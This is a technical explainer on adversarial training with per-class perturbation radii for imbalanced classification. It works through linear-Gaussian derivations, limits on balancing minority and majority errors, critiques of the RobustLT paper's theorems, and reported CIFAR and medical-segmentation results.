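At K = 10, training with equal radii gives the minority class an error rate about twelve times the majority's. Choosing radii that equalize the two rates cuts the minority's by more than two-thirds but raises the overall, frequency-weighted error rate from 0.073% to 0.135%. Among a million majority examples and 100,000 minority examples, minority errors fall from about 445 to 135, while majority errors rise from about 358 to 1,350, or roughly three new majority errors for each minority error prevented. At K = 50, there are between seven and eight new majority errors for each one prevented, and the overall error rate more than quadruples.

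Moving the intercept away from its single-radius value raises the overall error, because training both classes at the test radius already minimises it. The trade-off also worsens as the boundary approaches the midpoint. At the single-radius intercept, a tiny shift prevents as many minority errors as it adds majority errors, but close to the midpoint, each further minority error prevented adds K majority errors. How far to move the boundary therefore depends on how the errors are weighted. If both classes should count equally regardless of their size, b = 0 is the best choice, since it minimises the unweighted mean of the two class errors (at K = 10, this mean falls from 0.240% to 0.135%). If every example should count equally, the radii should be equal.

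We can check the derivatives on the same numbers. When the radii are equal and K = 10, moving the minority's attacked mean a small extra distance lowers b by 0.44 times that distance. Weakening the attack on the majority by the same distance lowers b by 0.56 times that distance.

For these weights, the intercept b that minimizes overall natural error (error without an attack) at K = 10 is ln 10/(2 · 4) = 0.29, whereas training with equal radii gives 0.38. As the radii move apart and b falls from 0.38 to 0.29, overall natural error improves and overall robust error gets worse, which is the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Dobriban and colleagues trace the best attainable combinations of the two, for an attacker with an ℓ2 limit, by moving the threshold of one linear classifier in the same way. Once b drops below 0.29, both overall errors rise and only the minority benefits.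 Zhou and colleagues argue that unequal radii can achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness because they widen the range of boundaries that training can reach. In this example, however, most of the move from 0.38 to zero lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's, rather than trading one overall error for the other.

The minority class improves in both natural and robust accuracy, with its natural error falling from 0.015% to 0.003%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this joint improvement is specific to the simple model. In their neural networks, class-wise radii did not always raise both accuracies together, which they attribute to limited model capacity.

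### What happens to the direction of the boundary

So far the weights w have been fixed, but training chooses w and b together. It isn't obvious how unequal radii affect w, because each class now has its own reduced margin and the two margins might favour different directions. The question doesn't arise in Zhou and colleagues' model, where every feature has the same mean, or in Zhang and colleagues' balancing theorem, which applies to a given w. The answer below is derived here rather than taken from either paper.

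Write ε̄ for the plain average of the two radii, (ε₊ + ε₋)/2. The worst attack on an example of class y leaves it at a distance y(⟨w,x⟩ + b) − ε_y‖w‖₁ from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. For both classes, this can be rewritten as

y(⟨w,x⟩ + b) − ε_y‖w‖₁ = y(⟨w,x⟩ + b̄) − ε̄‖w‖₁, where b̄ = b + (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁/2

The two changes cancel in the robust margin of each class. For the majority (y = +1), the change of intercept adds (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁/2 to the margin, and replacing ε₊ with ε̄ subtracts the same amount. For the minority (y = −1), both signs are reversed.

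The right-hand side describes a classifier with the same weights, a different intercept, and one radius ε̄ for both classes. Every classifier trained with unequal radii therefore has a partner trained with the average radius that gets the same result on every single attacked example. The partners have the same training loss, so the best one in one problem is the partner of the best one in the other. It follows that

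- the best w is the one that single-radius training at ε̄ would choose, and
- the best b is the single-radius intercept at ε̄, minus (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁/2.

The boundary's direction depends on the radii only through their average, and the difference between them shifts the boundary without rotating it. This holds for any data, not just Gaussian data, and for any loss that depends only on an example's signed score y(⟨w,x⟩ + b) under attack, such as the logistic loss, as long as training doesn't penalize the intercept.

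For Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions, the best w of length 1 is the one that maximises ⟨w,θ⟩ − ε̄‖w‖₁. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove this for a single radius by noting that a larger reduced margin lowers both classes' errors whatever the intercept is, so w can be chosen first. The solution subtracts ε̄ from the size of each feature's mean and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than that:

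w_j is proportional to sign(θ_j) · max(|θ_j| − ε̄, 0)

Suppose some features have mean 1 and others 0.5, and the radii are 0.3 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. An attack on the minority can flip the sign of a weak feature's mean, but the average radius is 0.45, so the classifier still gives the weak features a little weight (0.05 for every 0.55 on a strong one). If the minority's radius rises to 0.8, the average becomes 0.55 and the classifier ignores the weak features for both classes. Zhang and colleagues assume that each class's radius lies between the means of the weak and strong features in their analysis of which radii improve robustness. But the best linear classifier relies only on strong features even if only the average radius lies in that range.

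A curved boundary would not lower the training risk further. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show this for a single ℓ∞ radius by considering a weaker attacker, who adds one fixed shift to every majority example and the opposite shift to every minority example. The result is two shifted Gaussians, for which the best classifier is linear. Every classifier has at least as much error against the full attacker as against the weaker one. The linear classifier has the same error against both, so no other classifier can have lower error against the full attacker. With unequal radii, the two shifts have different lengths, but the rest of the proof is the same.

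### Spreading the radii around the test radius

Balancing the classes by raising only the minority's radius has a weakness: it can change the boundary's direction as well as its intercept. It raises the average radius, which changes the best weights unless all features have means of the same size. The balancing radius computed for the old weights is then slightly wrong, and the new direction is the best one for a radius larger than the test radius.

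Both problems disappear if the radii move in opposite directions. Let ε be the test radius and M the reduced margin at that radius. Train the majority at ε − δ and the minority at ε + δ. The average is still ε, so w is still the best direction for the test attack, and b = σ² ln K/(2M) − δ‖w‖₁. The intercept is zero when

δ = σ² ln K / (2M‖w‖₁)

The result is exactly the classifier that single-radius training would find on balanced data. In the 16-feature example with K = 10, δ‖w‖₁ is 0.38, so the attacks should move the two means by 0.62 and 1.38. Leaving the majority's attack at 1 meant raising the minority's to 1.90. At K = 50 the difference is larger still, with 0.35 and 1.65 instead of 1 and 2.92. (If K is large enough, the formula asks for a negative majority radius, which would mean perturbing majority examples to make them easier.)

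However, the same identity shows that a linear classifier doesn't need unequal radii. Training with the single radius ε̄ and then subtracting (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁/2 from the intercept gives an identical classifier. Unequal radii can undo the effect of class imbalance on the boundary, but the linear theory gives no reason to prefer them to a change of threshold. Any advantage would have to come from what a linear model leaves out. In a neural network, an attack of a given radius does more damage to some images than to others, and the features change with the training examples, so the two procedures are no longer equivalent.

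## When can no choice of radii equalise the classes?

A shift of the threshold can equalise the errors of the two Gaussian classes at any imbalance ratio, but unequal radii cannot. The balancing formula is M₋ = √(M₊² − 2σ² ln K), and it has no solution if the expression under the root is negative. For a given majority radius, a balancing minority radius therefore exists only if

M₊² ≥ 2σ² ln K, that is, K ≤ exp(M₊²/(2σ²))

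In the example with 16 features, M₊ = 3 and σ = 1, so the limit is e^4.5, or about 90. At that ratio the attack has to move the minority's mean to the midpoint between the classes.

This is the threshold in Zhou and colleagues' corollary on when a larger minority radius helps the minority, except that their inequality is strict. Exactly at the threshold, the only radius that balances the classes is the feature mean η, which they exclude by considering only radii below η.

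The limit depends on how well separated the classes are. With the boundary at the midpoint, both classes have an error of Φ(−M₊/σ) under an attack at the majority's training radius, so we can restate the limit in terms of that error:

| Error of each class with b = 0, at the majority's training radius | Largest K that a minority radius can balance |
|---|---|
| 0.135% | 90 |
| 1% | 15 |
| 5% | 3.9 |
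| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 |

If the majority's training radius is the test radius, balancing the classes at K = 50 requires a robust error of at most 0.26%. Image classifiers have much higher robust errors. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on balanced CIFAR-10, had a robust error of 54% under twenty-step PGD. Errors with ten classes aren't directly comparable with errors for two, but the gap is so large that the balancing formula can't be used to choose radii for the image benchmarks.

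Some of the toy examples that Cho and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem also exceed the limit. The examples use two features with mean 1 and unit variance, a radius of 0.5, and imbalance ratios of 1, 2 and 5. The limit is e^0.25, or about 1.28, so changing the minority's radius alone could not equalise the classes at ratios of 2 or 5.

### Why a larger minority radius can backfire

What happens past the limit is easier to see if we write S for M₊ + M₋, the distance between the two attacked means. The intercept formula then becomes

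b = σ² ln K / S + S/2 − M₊

Raising the minority's radius lowers S. As the derivative of b showed, this helps the minority only until S falls to σ√(2 ln K), where b reaches its minimum, σ√(2 ln K) − M₊. If K is above the limit, this minimum is still positive, and raising the radius further moves the boundary back towards the minority.

Here is the 16-feature example with K = 1,000. The majority's training radius is 0.25, and so is the test radius.

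| Minority's training radius | b | Minority's robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.7% |
| 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.4% |
| 1.25 | 1.45 | 6.1% |
| 1.50 | 4.41 | 92% |

The best minority radius cuts the minority's error to about a third, but the majority's error is only 0.01%. At a radius of 1.75, the class means coincide under attack, and the best classifier assigns every input to the majority class.

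At the turning point, b is at its lowest and equals M₋. The training attack has then pushed the minority's mean exactly onto the boundary, so half of the minority's attacked training examples are on the wrong side. Up to that point, a stronger attack brings more minority examples close to the boundary, where a small shift in it could correct them. Past it, most of them are too far on the wrong side for a small shift to correct, so the classifier adds few errors by moving the boundary to favour the majority. Minimising the logistic loss gives the same best boundary as minimising the number of errors, because the attacked classes are two Gaussians with equal spread.

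In this model, raising the minority's radius from a common starting value helps only if the minority's error under the training attack is below one half. With M₊ = 3, this condition holds up to K = e^18, about 66 million, so over a huge range of K a larger radius helps but can't balance the classes. When the classes are closer together, that range can vanish. In the earlier example with four coordinates, K = 10 and a radius of 0.5, the minority's error under attack was already 56%, and *any* increase in its radius alone makes it worse.

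In this model, a rarer class should get a larger radius only below the limit. Past the limit, the minority radius that comes closest to balance shrinks as the class gets rarer, from 1.0 at K = 90 to 0.82 at K = 1,000 and 0.44 at K = 1,000,000.

(Below the limit there are actually two balancing radii, one on each side of the turning point. At K = 50 they are 0.73 and 1.27. The formula gives the smaller one, which is surely the one to use, since at the larger one the classifier gets 86% of the minority's attacked training examples wrong.)

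### Lowering the majority's radius

The limit on K depends on M₊, so a smaller majority radius raises it. For K = 1,000, the majority's radius must be at most 0.07. If the majority's radius is zero, so training leaves its examples unperturbed, a minority radius of 0.63 balances the classes, and the limit on K is e^8, about 2,980.

That is as far as ordinary radii can go in this example. In general ⟨w,θ⟩ can't exceed ‖θ‖₂, so no pair of non-negative radii equalises the classes if

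K > exp(‖θ‖₂²/(2σ²))

The four-coordinate example is such a case, because e² is 7.4 and K is 10. But some radii come close to equalising the classes. With an unperturbed majority and a minority radius of 0.93, b falls from 1.15 to 0.15, and the errors under attack at 0.5 are 12.6% for the majority and 19.7% for the minority. With equal radii, they are 1.6% and 56.0%.

Under the symmetric scheme, which lowers the majority's radius and raises the minority's by the same amount, the majority's radius reaches zero sooner. In the 16-feature example, the scheme can balance class ratios only up to e^6, about 400, but it keeps the average radius equal to the test radius.

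Allowing a negative majority radius, which makes the majority's examples easier, removes the limit. Zhou and colleagues call such inputs anti-adversaries. An anti-adversarial radius of 0.25 for the majority gives M₊ = 5 and a limit of about 268,000. Their corollary for this case keeps the condition for ordinary attacks, which here would be K < 90, far stricter than necessary.

### The square-root rule

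Zhang and colleagues conclude from their theory that the gap between the two radii should be proportional to √(ln K), and RobustLT uses this scaling. However, only their upper bound on the gap has this shape. Multiplied by ‖w‖₁, the exact gap is

M₊ − √(M₊² − 2σ² ln K)

For small K this is approximately σ² ln K/M₊. For M₊ = 3 and σ = 1, the values are:

| K | Exact gap | Approximation, σ² ln K/M₊ | Upper bound, σ√(2 ln K) |
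|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 2.80 |
| 90 | 2.98 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The bound is about five times too large at K = 2. A scaling constant can correct its overall size but not how it changes with K. If we choose the constant to make the square-root rule correct at K = 50, the rule gives a gap of 0.81 at K = 2, where 0.24 is enough. This makes b = −0.27, so the rarer class has the lower error.

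Long-tailed CIFAR-10 has many classes that are only slightly rarer than the most common one, so it matters how the extra radius grows with K. For cars, the second most common class, ln K is one ninth of its value for trucks, the rarest. The square-root rule gives cars a third of the trucks' extra radius, while a rule proportional to ln K would give them a ninth, and the exact two-class formula with M₊ = 3 gives about 8%. In the symmetric scheme, the gap is exactly proportional to ln K at every ratio.

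Zhang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the square root is "not universal" and depends on the linear classifier and Gaussian data. They still want to keep the monotonic relation between imbalance and radius. Narrowing the claim this way is sensible, but even with a linear classifier and Gaussian data, the balancing gap isn't a square root, and the monotonic relation holds only below the limit.

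### Do the radii that balance the classes also make both more robust?

Two other theorems in the RobustLT paper lead to the claim that well-chosen radii can deliver robustness and balance together. Both need repair.

In the paper's model, d₁ features are strong (mean μ₁) and the rest are weak (mean μ₂). According to Theorem 4.1, if the test radius and both training radii lie between these two means, a training step never lowers the weight of a strong feature, never raises the weight of a weak one, and never raises the robust error of either class.

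The claim about robust errors doesn't follow. The proof compares the reduced margin M at the test radius before and after the step but omits the change in b, which always lowers one class's error and raises the other's. Both errors can therefore fall only if M rises by at least as much as b changes.

We can construct a counterexample by adding weak features with mean 0.2 to the 16-feature example. The best classifier for a single radius of 0.25 ignores these features. If we start from that classifier and train with the balancing radii for K = 10, which are 0.25 and 0.48, the weights stay the same, b drops from 0.38 to zero, and the majority's robust error rises from 0.036% to 0.135%. Every radius lies between 0.2 and 1, as the theorem requires.

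The proof of the claim about individual weights also has a gap. It changes one weight while holding the others fixed, but the weight vector must have length 1. If the previous classifier relied too heavily on one strong feature, the next training step lowers that feature's weight.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. If the *average* training radius lies between the two feature means, the best classifier drops the weak features and has the largest possible M at the test radius, so the new radii can't reduce M. If they also bring b from a positive value to zero, the minority's robust error can't rise and the unweighted mean of the two robust errors is the lowest a linear classifier can achieve, though the majority's robust error may well rise.

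Theorem 4.4 combines this result with the balancing theorem. It states that the majority radii that satisfy both form the interval from μ₂ to A − σ√(2 ln K)/‖w‖₁, where A = ⟨w,θ⟩/‖w‖₁, and that this interval is never empty. But its upper end falls as K grows, so the interval is empty unless

K < exp( ‖w‖₁²(A − μ₂)²/(2σ²) )

Neither the theorem nor its proof contains such a condition. The most favourable weights are equal on all strong features and zero elsewhere. With these weights, the condition becomes K < exp(d₁(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²)), and this limit is about 167 in the example with weak features of mean 0.2. Weights that rely partly on weak features give a lower limit.

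The interval is also narrower than it needs to be, because only the average radius determines which features the classifier uses. For K = 1,000, radii of 0 and 0.63 average 0.32, which is above 0.2. The classifier still ignores the weak features and the classes are balanced, although the majority's radius is outside the interval. A correct version of the theorem would therefore limit K, but less strictly than the paper's interval implies.

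### Moving the boundary directly

None of these limits applies to changing the intercept directly. In the four-coordinate example at K = 10, where no pair of non-negative radii equalises the classes, setting b to zero gives both classes an error of 15.9% under attack. One can find this intercept without knowing σ or M by attacking held-out examples of both classes at the test radius and moving the threshold until the two error rates are equal. Every shift lowers one rate and raises the other, so the rates must cross.

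In the basic model the crossing point is the same at every test radius, but this depends on the two classes having the same spread. If their standard deviations are σ₊ and σ₋, the errors are equal at

b = M(σ₊ − σ₋)/(σ₊ + σ₋)

which changes with the test radius through M. Suppose ⟨w,θ⟩ = 4, the test attack moves each mean by 1, and the minority is twice as spread out as the majority, with σ₊ = 1 and σ₋ = 2. The intercept that equalises natural errors is −1.33, and both are then 0.4%. Under attack, the same classifier has an error of 4.8% on the majority and 1.5% on the minority. Equal robust errors require b = −1. No radii and no threshold can equalise both kinds of error for these weights, and a formula that uses only class counts can't find either intercept. With unequal spreads the best boundary is also curved, even without an attack, so a single intercept no longer describes all the ways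 in which it can favour one class.

A direct shift works best after training. Adding a constant for each class to the scores inside the loss can lose its effect if training continues after the classifier fits every training example. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) describes additive constants as useful early in training and multiplicative factors as critical in this late phase. With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier keep growing in the late phase, so a fixed constant becomes negligible next to the scores. The shift due to unequal radii equals (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁/2, so it grows with the weights and doesn't fade. In a linear model, this is an advantage over additive constants in the loss, but not over a threshold chosen after training.

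### When there are few minority examples

The formulas so far assume unlimited data, in which case the balanced error doesn't depend on K. With a finite sample it does, because a rarer minority class leaves fewer examples for estimating where that class lies.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, work out what this does to a linear classifier without attacks. They let the number of examples and the number of features grow in proportion, with so many features that a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly. The classifier they study is the support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training example. With σ = 1 and the signs used here, its errors on new data are

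Majority: Φ( −b − r‖θ‖₂ )

Minority: Φ( b − r‖θ‖₂ )

where r is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one. With unlimited data r would be 1. Setting b to zero still equalises the errors, but at Φ(−r‖θ‖₂), and this balanced error rises as the minority becomes rarer.

Lyu and colleagues also study a version with a larger required margin for the minority than for the majority, and prove that it has the same direction as the ordinary support vector machine and differs only in its intercept. Unequal radii have the same effect if the attack is bounded in ℓ2 length and training maximises the margin under attack. The average radius reduces every example's margin equally, so it doesn't change which boundary is best, and the difference between the radii moves the intercept by (ε₋ − ε₊)/2. As long as the average radius is smaller than the original margin, there is no ln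 K term and no reversal. The reversal comes from overlap between the attacked classes, so it may never occur in a model with enough features to separate its training data even under attack.

A different limit takes its place. In a second analysis, Lyu and colleagues let the imbalance grow along with the number of features. Write q for the number of minority examples per feature. The outcome depends on how q compares with the separation of the classes:

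| Minority examples per feature | Result |
|---|---|
| q far above 1/‖θ‖₂² | Both errors approach zero without any rebalancing |
| q between 1/‖θ‖₂⁴ and 1/‖θ‖₂², and far from both | The minority's error approaches 100% without rebalancing and zero with a suitable shift |
| q far below 1/‖θ‖₂⁴ | The mean of the two errors is no better than guessing, whatever the shift |

With so few minority examples, the learned direction is almost unrelated to the true one, so moving the boundary along it is useless. This limit applies to both unequal ℓ2 radii and a direct shift of the boundary, since neither changes the direction.

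ℓ∞ attacks are different because the average radius also affects the direction. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, calculated the exact errors of adversarial training with one radius in the same kind of high-dimensional setting, and checked them in simulations with 200 features. The best training radius was typically larger than the test radius, and the difference grew as the number of examples per feature fell. Raising only the minority's radius puts the average radius above the test radius, which is a drawback with unlimited data but could improve the direction when data are scarce.

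That is an inference from results for a single radius, and those results don't cover imbalance. The classifier has no intercept in Taheri and colleagues' analysis or in the closely related *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020). Both allow the two classes to have different frequencies, but without an intercept the frequencies make no difference, because y⟨w,x⟩ has the same distribution in both classes. No theory yet seems to combine a finite imbalanced sample, an intercept and a separate radius for each class.

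## How can radii be set from class counts?

The balancing formula requires the spread of the data and the classifier's margin, which nobody knows for photographs, so practical rules use only the class counts. The crudest rule uses the counts to identify the rare class, then adversarially perturbs only that class's training examples. Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker introduced this rule for medical scans as asymmetric adversarial training in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019) and extended the tests in *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation* (2021). RobustLT is a graded version that sets a different radius for each class.

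### Attacking only the rare class

Segmenting a scan means labelling every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as part of some structure or as background. The structure is usually tiny. The brain scans that Li and colleagues used had on average 713 background voxels for every voxel of tumour core.

When they trained networks on fewer scans, the networks missed more of the tumour but hardly raised more false alarms. They attribute this to memorisation. A network can fit a handful of tumours with features specific to those cases, which respond only weakly to a new tumour, so its scores for new tumours shift towards the decision boundary and sometimes cross it. The background is too varied to memorise, so the network learns general features for it and its background scores stay where they were. Attacking the tumour examples during training should keep their scores further from the boundary, so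 that they can shift somewhat without crossing it.

The training loss for an example x is

L(x, y) + L(x + l·d/‖d‖₂, y)

where d is the direction of a tiny perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible, and l is the length of the step that training takes in that direction. Ordinary adversarial training adds the second term for both classes, and the asymmetric version adds it only for the rare one. In effect the tumour has a radius of l, in the ℓ2 norm, and the background has a radius of zero.

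Li and colleagues scored the results with the Dice coefficient, the harmonic mean of sensitivity (the share of the tumour that the network finds) and precision (the share of its tumour labels that are right). These are the Dice scores, in per cent, on 95 new brain scans:

| Training scans | No adversarial training | Attacks on both classes | Attacks on tumour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 58.5 |
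| 19 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 38 | 64.9 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| 95 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

With ten training scans, attacking only the tumour raised sensitivity from 41.0% to 50.8% and lowered precision from 83.5% to 80.1%, as one would expect if the boundary had moved towards the background. The same comparison also covered stroke lesions and kidney tumours, for a total of ten combinations of task and training-set size. The asymmetric version had a higher Dice score than both the symmetric version and no adversarial training in all ten. Attacking both classes was worse than no adversarial training in seven.

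The individual scores are less reliable than that count, because the tables give no spread between runs. In a test with ten scans, step lengths of 2.5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave scores of 50.3, 58.1, 58.5, 53.8 and 56.6. This irregular pattern suggests a few points of noise, and the main comparison uses the step length that happened to score best.

Class frequencies alone can't explain the benefit of unequal radii. Li and colleagues already drew half of their training samples from the tumour, and raising that share to 80% lowered the Dice score with ten scans from 50.4 to 45.5. It is less clear whether unequal radii did more than a change of threshold would have, because the comparison doesn't include an adjusted threshold. Li and colleagues argue that a threshold chosen on validation scans may not suit new ones, since the model's scores drift on unseen data. That is a good reason not to tune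 the threshold on training scans, but validation scans are also unseen and should show much the same drift.

Li and colleagues also never attacked the finished networks. All the scores are for clean scans, so the experiments support unequal radii as a treatment for imbalance but don't test robustness. They mention that a number between 0 and 1 for each class's rarity could replace the all-or-nothing choice, and RobustLT does something similar.

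### The RobustLT formula

Zhang and colleagues write K_y for the imbalance ratio between the most common class and class y. The training radius of class y is

ε_y = (1 − α)·ε + α·ε·√(ln K_y) / Σ_y′ P(y′)·√(ln K_y′)

where ε is the usual single radius and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Every class gets the first part. The second part is zero for the most common class, since ln 1 = 0, and grows with rarity. With α = 0 the formula gives ordinary adversarial training. The square root comes from the upper bound on the gap in the two-class theory. (Zhang and colleagues at first called the method RAIL, and the name survives in some of their tables.)

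The sum in the denominator is the average of √(ln K_y) over the training images. Dividing by it makes the second part average αε, so the radii average exactly ε whatever α is. For CIFAR-10 at K = 50, with ε = 8/255 and α = 0.3, the average of √(ln K_y) is 0.652 and the radii are:

| Class | Training images | Radius (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 5,000 | 5.6 |
| Car | 3,237 | 8.0 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 9.0 |
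| Cat | 1,357 | 9.8 |
| Deer | 879 | 10.5 |
| Dog | 569 | 11.0 |
| Frog | 368 | 11.5 |
| Horse | 239 | 12.0 |
| Ship | 154 | 12.5 |
| Truck | 100 | 12.9 |

For any α above zero, planes are the only class with a training radius below the test radius of 8/255. They make up 36% of the images, enough to offset the larger radii of the eight rarest classes (the radius for cars is almost exactly 8/255). On CIFAR-100 at K = 10, where Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, the radii range from 4/255 to 11.8/255. The 26 most common classes, which contain half of the training images, then have training radii below the test radius, so the model faces stronger attacks on those classes in testing than in training.

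PGD also needs a different step size for each class. With the settings of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of 2/255, an attack can move at most 14/255, barely more than the trucks' radius. RobustLT multiplies the step size by ε_y/ε, which gives 3.2/255 for trucks and 1.4/255 for planes. The number of steps stays the same, so the search is equally thorough for every class relative to its radius.

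### Why the average stays at ε

Zhang and colleagues want to limit how far the attack moves the training data as a whole, which they measure with a Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the ordinary Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average distance the grains travel when we turn one pile into the other with as little total movement as possible. Zhang and colleagues aim to keep a different version, W∞, below ε. W∞ is the longest distance any grain has to travel.

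The average radius is an upper limit on W₁, so the constraint controls the typical movement but not the largest. The paper mistakenly argues that the average radius limits W∞, but an average can't limit a maximum. Truck images may move by 12.9/255 however little the plane images move. The constraint is still convenient in practice because it links the two parts of the formula and leaves only α to tune.

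This average weights each class by its number of images. The plain average of the ten radii in the table is 10.3/255. In the linear two-class model, the plain average of the two radii determines which features the classifier uses. If something similar holds for networks, RobustLT resembles training with a single radius well above the test radius, plus a shift between the classes. Zhang and colleagues don't report an ordinary run at about 10/255, which would show how much of RobustLT's effect comes from the larger radius alone.

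Holding the image-weighted average fixed also has an odd consequence for two classes, the case that the theory covers. The average of √(ln K_y) is then √(ln K)/(K + 1), so the square roots cancel and the minority's radius is

ε₋ = (1 + αK)·ε

The minority radius grows linearly with K, because a very rare class can have a very large radius and barely raise the average. In the 16-feature example with K = 10 and a test radius of 0.25, setting α = 0.3 gives the majority a radius of 0.175 and the minority a radius of 1.0, which cancels the minority's whole distance from the midpoint. The best intercept is then −0.95, far on the majority's side. Under the test attack, the error is 2.0% on the majority and 0.004% on the minority, compared with 0.036% and 0.445% for equal radii. This overcorrects for the imbalance, and an α of about 0.08 would equalize the two error rates. At K = 50, α = 0.3 gives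 a minority radius of 4, and the best classifier labels everything as majority.

This doesn't happen with ten classes of steadily falling size, because the middle classes make up much of the average. At α = 0.3, the trucks' radius is 11.0/255 for K = 10, 12.9/255 for K = 50 and 13.8/255 for K = 100. But the values of α that work on these benchmarks are no guide for a data set with two or three classes.

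### Raising the radii gradually

RobustLT's other component is a warm-up. In epoch t of a run of T epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), class y has the radius

ε_y(t) = min( (t − 1)/(βT), 1 ) · ε_y

so the radii start at zero and rise in a straight line over the first βT epochs. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.8. In a run of 100 epochs, training would then begin on clean images, truck attacks would pass 8/255 about halfway through, and the radii in the table would apply only from epoch 81. Warm-ups are common on balanced data too, but as Zhang and colleagues note, they usually last no more than a fifth of the run and make little difference.

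The reason they give for such a long warm-up starts from a quirk of adversarial training. Each version of the model learns from attacks aimed at the version before it. Once the weights change, different attacks work best, so doing well on the old attacks is only useful if the new ones are similar. One of their theorems makes this precise. Let L_t be the model's loss, after training step t, on the attacked examples it has just trained on. Let D_t be a quantity that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the data as attacked before that step and the data as attacked after it. Then, for any non-negative weights r₁, …, r_T that add up to T,

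final robust risk ≤ (1/T)·Σ r_t·L_t + (1/T)·Σ (r₁ + … + r_t)·D_t

An attacked image always lies within its radius of the clean image, so two attacked versions of the same image can't be far apart if both radii are small. Weak attacks therefore keep D_t small. Zhang and colleagues use weak attacks early in training, when the model changes fastest.

The theorem supports this plan less than it seems to. The factor in front of D_t never falls as t increases, so early shifts get the least weight in the bound. We can even set r_T = T and all the other weights to zero, which reduces the bound to L_T + D_T, the loss and shift at the last step. The case for a long warm-up therefore has to rest on experiments.

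### Results with plain adversarial training and AWP

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with and without RobustLT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the first 20 classes of TinyImageNet. For each setting, they drew the long-tailed training set at random three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. They tested the networks against twenty-step PGD with the usual radius of 8/255.

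On CIFAR-10 at K = 50, RobustLT raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 27.28% to 28.97% overall and from 13.71% to 16.36% on the tail. With AWP, it raised robust accuracy from 28.50% to 29.11% overall and from 14.90% to 16.46% on the tail. The table gives robust accuracies (%) at other imbalance ratios.

| Base method | Data | K | Overall, alone | Overall, with RobustLT | Tail, alone | Tail, with RobustLT |
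|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 35.07 ± 0.09 | 37.15 ± 0.15 | 24.45 ± 0.19 | 28.14 ± 0.27 |
| Plain | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 25.18 ± 0.15 | 27.23 ± 0.05 | 10.87 ± 0.29 | 13.73 ± 0.08 |
| Plain | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 19.34 ± 0.10 | 20.15 ± 0.36 | 18.03 ± 0.09 | 19.65 ± 0.43 |
| Plain | CIFAR-100 | 50 | 12.86 ± 0.17 | 13.61 ± 0.22 | 9.37 ± 0.30 | 10.75 ± 0.32 |
| AWP | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36.78 ± 0.31 | 37.22 ± 0.24 | 26.08 ± 0.28 | 27.73 ± 0.25 |
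| AWP | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 26.18 ± 0.17 | 26.49 ± 0.21 | 11.74 ± 0.30 | 13.02 ± 0.15 |
| AWP | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 20.87 ± 0.05 | 21.76 ± 0.12 | 19.39 ± 0.06 | 20.96 ± 0.07 |
| AWP | CIFAR-100 | 50 | 13.65 ± 0.27 | 14.39 ± 0.15 | 9.93 ± 0.36 | 11.24 ± 0.16 |

The tail gains of 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points are well outside the spread, but they are small compared with the remaining error. At K = 100, the network still misclassifies 86% of tail images under attack. The overall gains with AWP on CIFAR-10 are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero with three draws.

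From the overall and tail figures, we can work out how robust accuracy changed on planes and cars, the two most common classes of CIFAR-10. With plain adversarial training, it fell from 77.6% to 73.2% at K = 10 and from 82.4% to 81.2% at K = 100. With AWP at K = 100, it fell from 83.9% to 80.4%. So the common classes lose some accuracy, as in the linear model, but on a test set with equal numbers of each class, the gains on the other classes outweigh this loss.

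The benefit of adding RobustLT to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 at K = 10 is probably smaller than it looks. Tail robust accuracy rose from 13.28% ± 0.27 to 16.32% ± 0.15, about twice the gain at either K = 5 or K = 50. But the baseline seems oddly low, since the figures at those two ratios suggest about 15%. Three rival add-on methods in the same comparison all reached between 15.0% and 15.4%, so RobustLT's one-point lead over them may be a better estimate of its benefit than its three-point gain over the baseline.

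TinyImageNet offers little evidence either way. With plain adversarial training, tail robust accuracy rose from 14.04% ± 0.60 to 14.71% ± 0.21. The 16 tail classes have 50 validation images each, 800 in total, so the gain is about five images per run. With AWP alone, overall robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the three draws, which would hide an effect as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

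RobustLT's gains differ more between the two base methods under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at K = 50, RobustLT raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.15% ± 0.15 to 27.49% ± 0.34 with plain adversarial training, but only from 27.50% ± 0.36 to 27.59% ± 0.40 with AWP. With AWP, the main overall benefit of RobustLT is better accuracy on clean images, which rose from 59.66% to 65.22%.

### How much does each component add?

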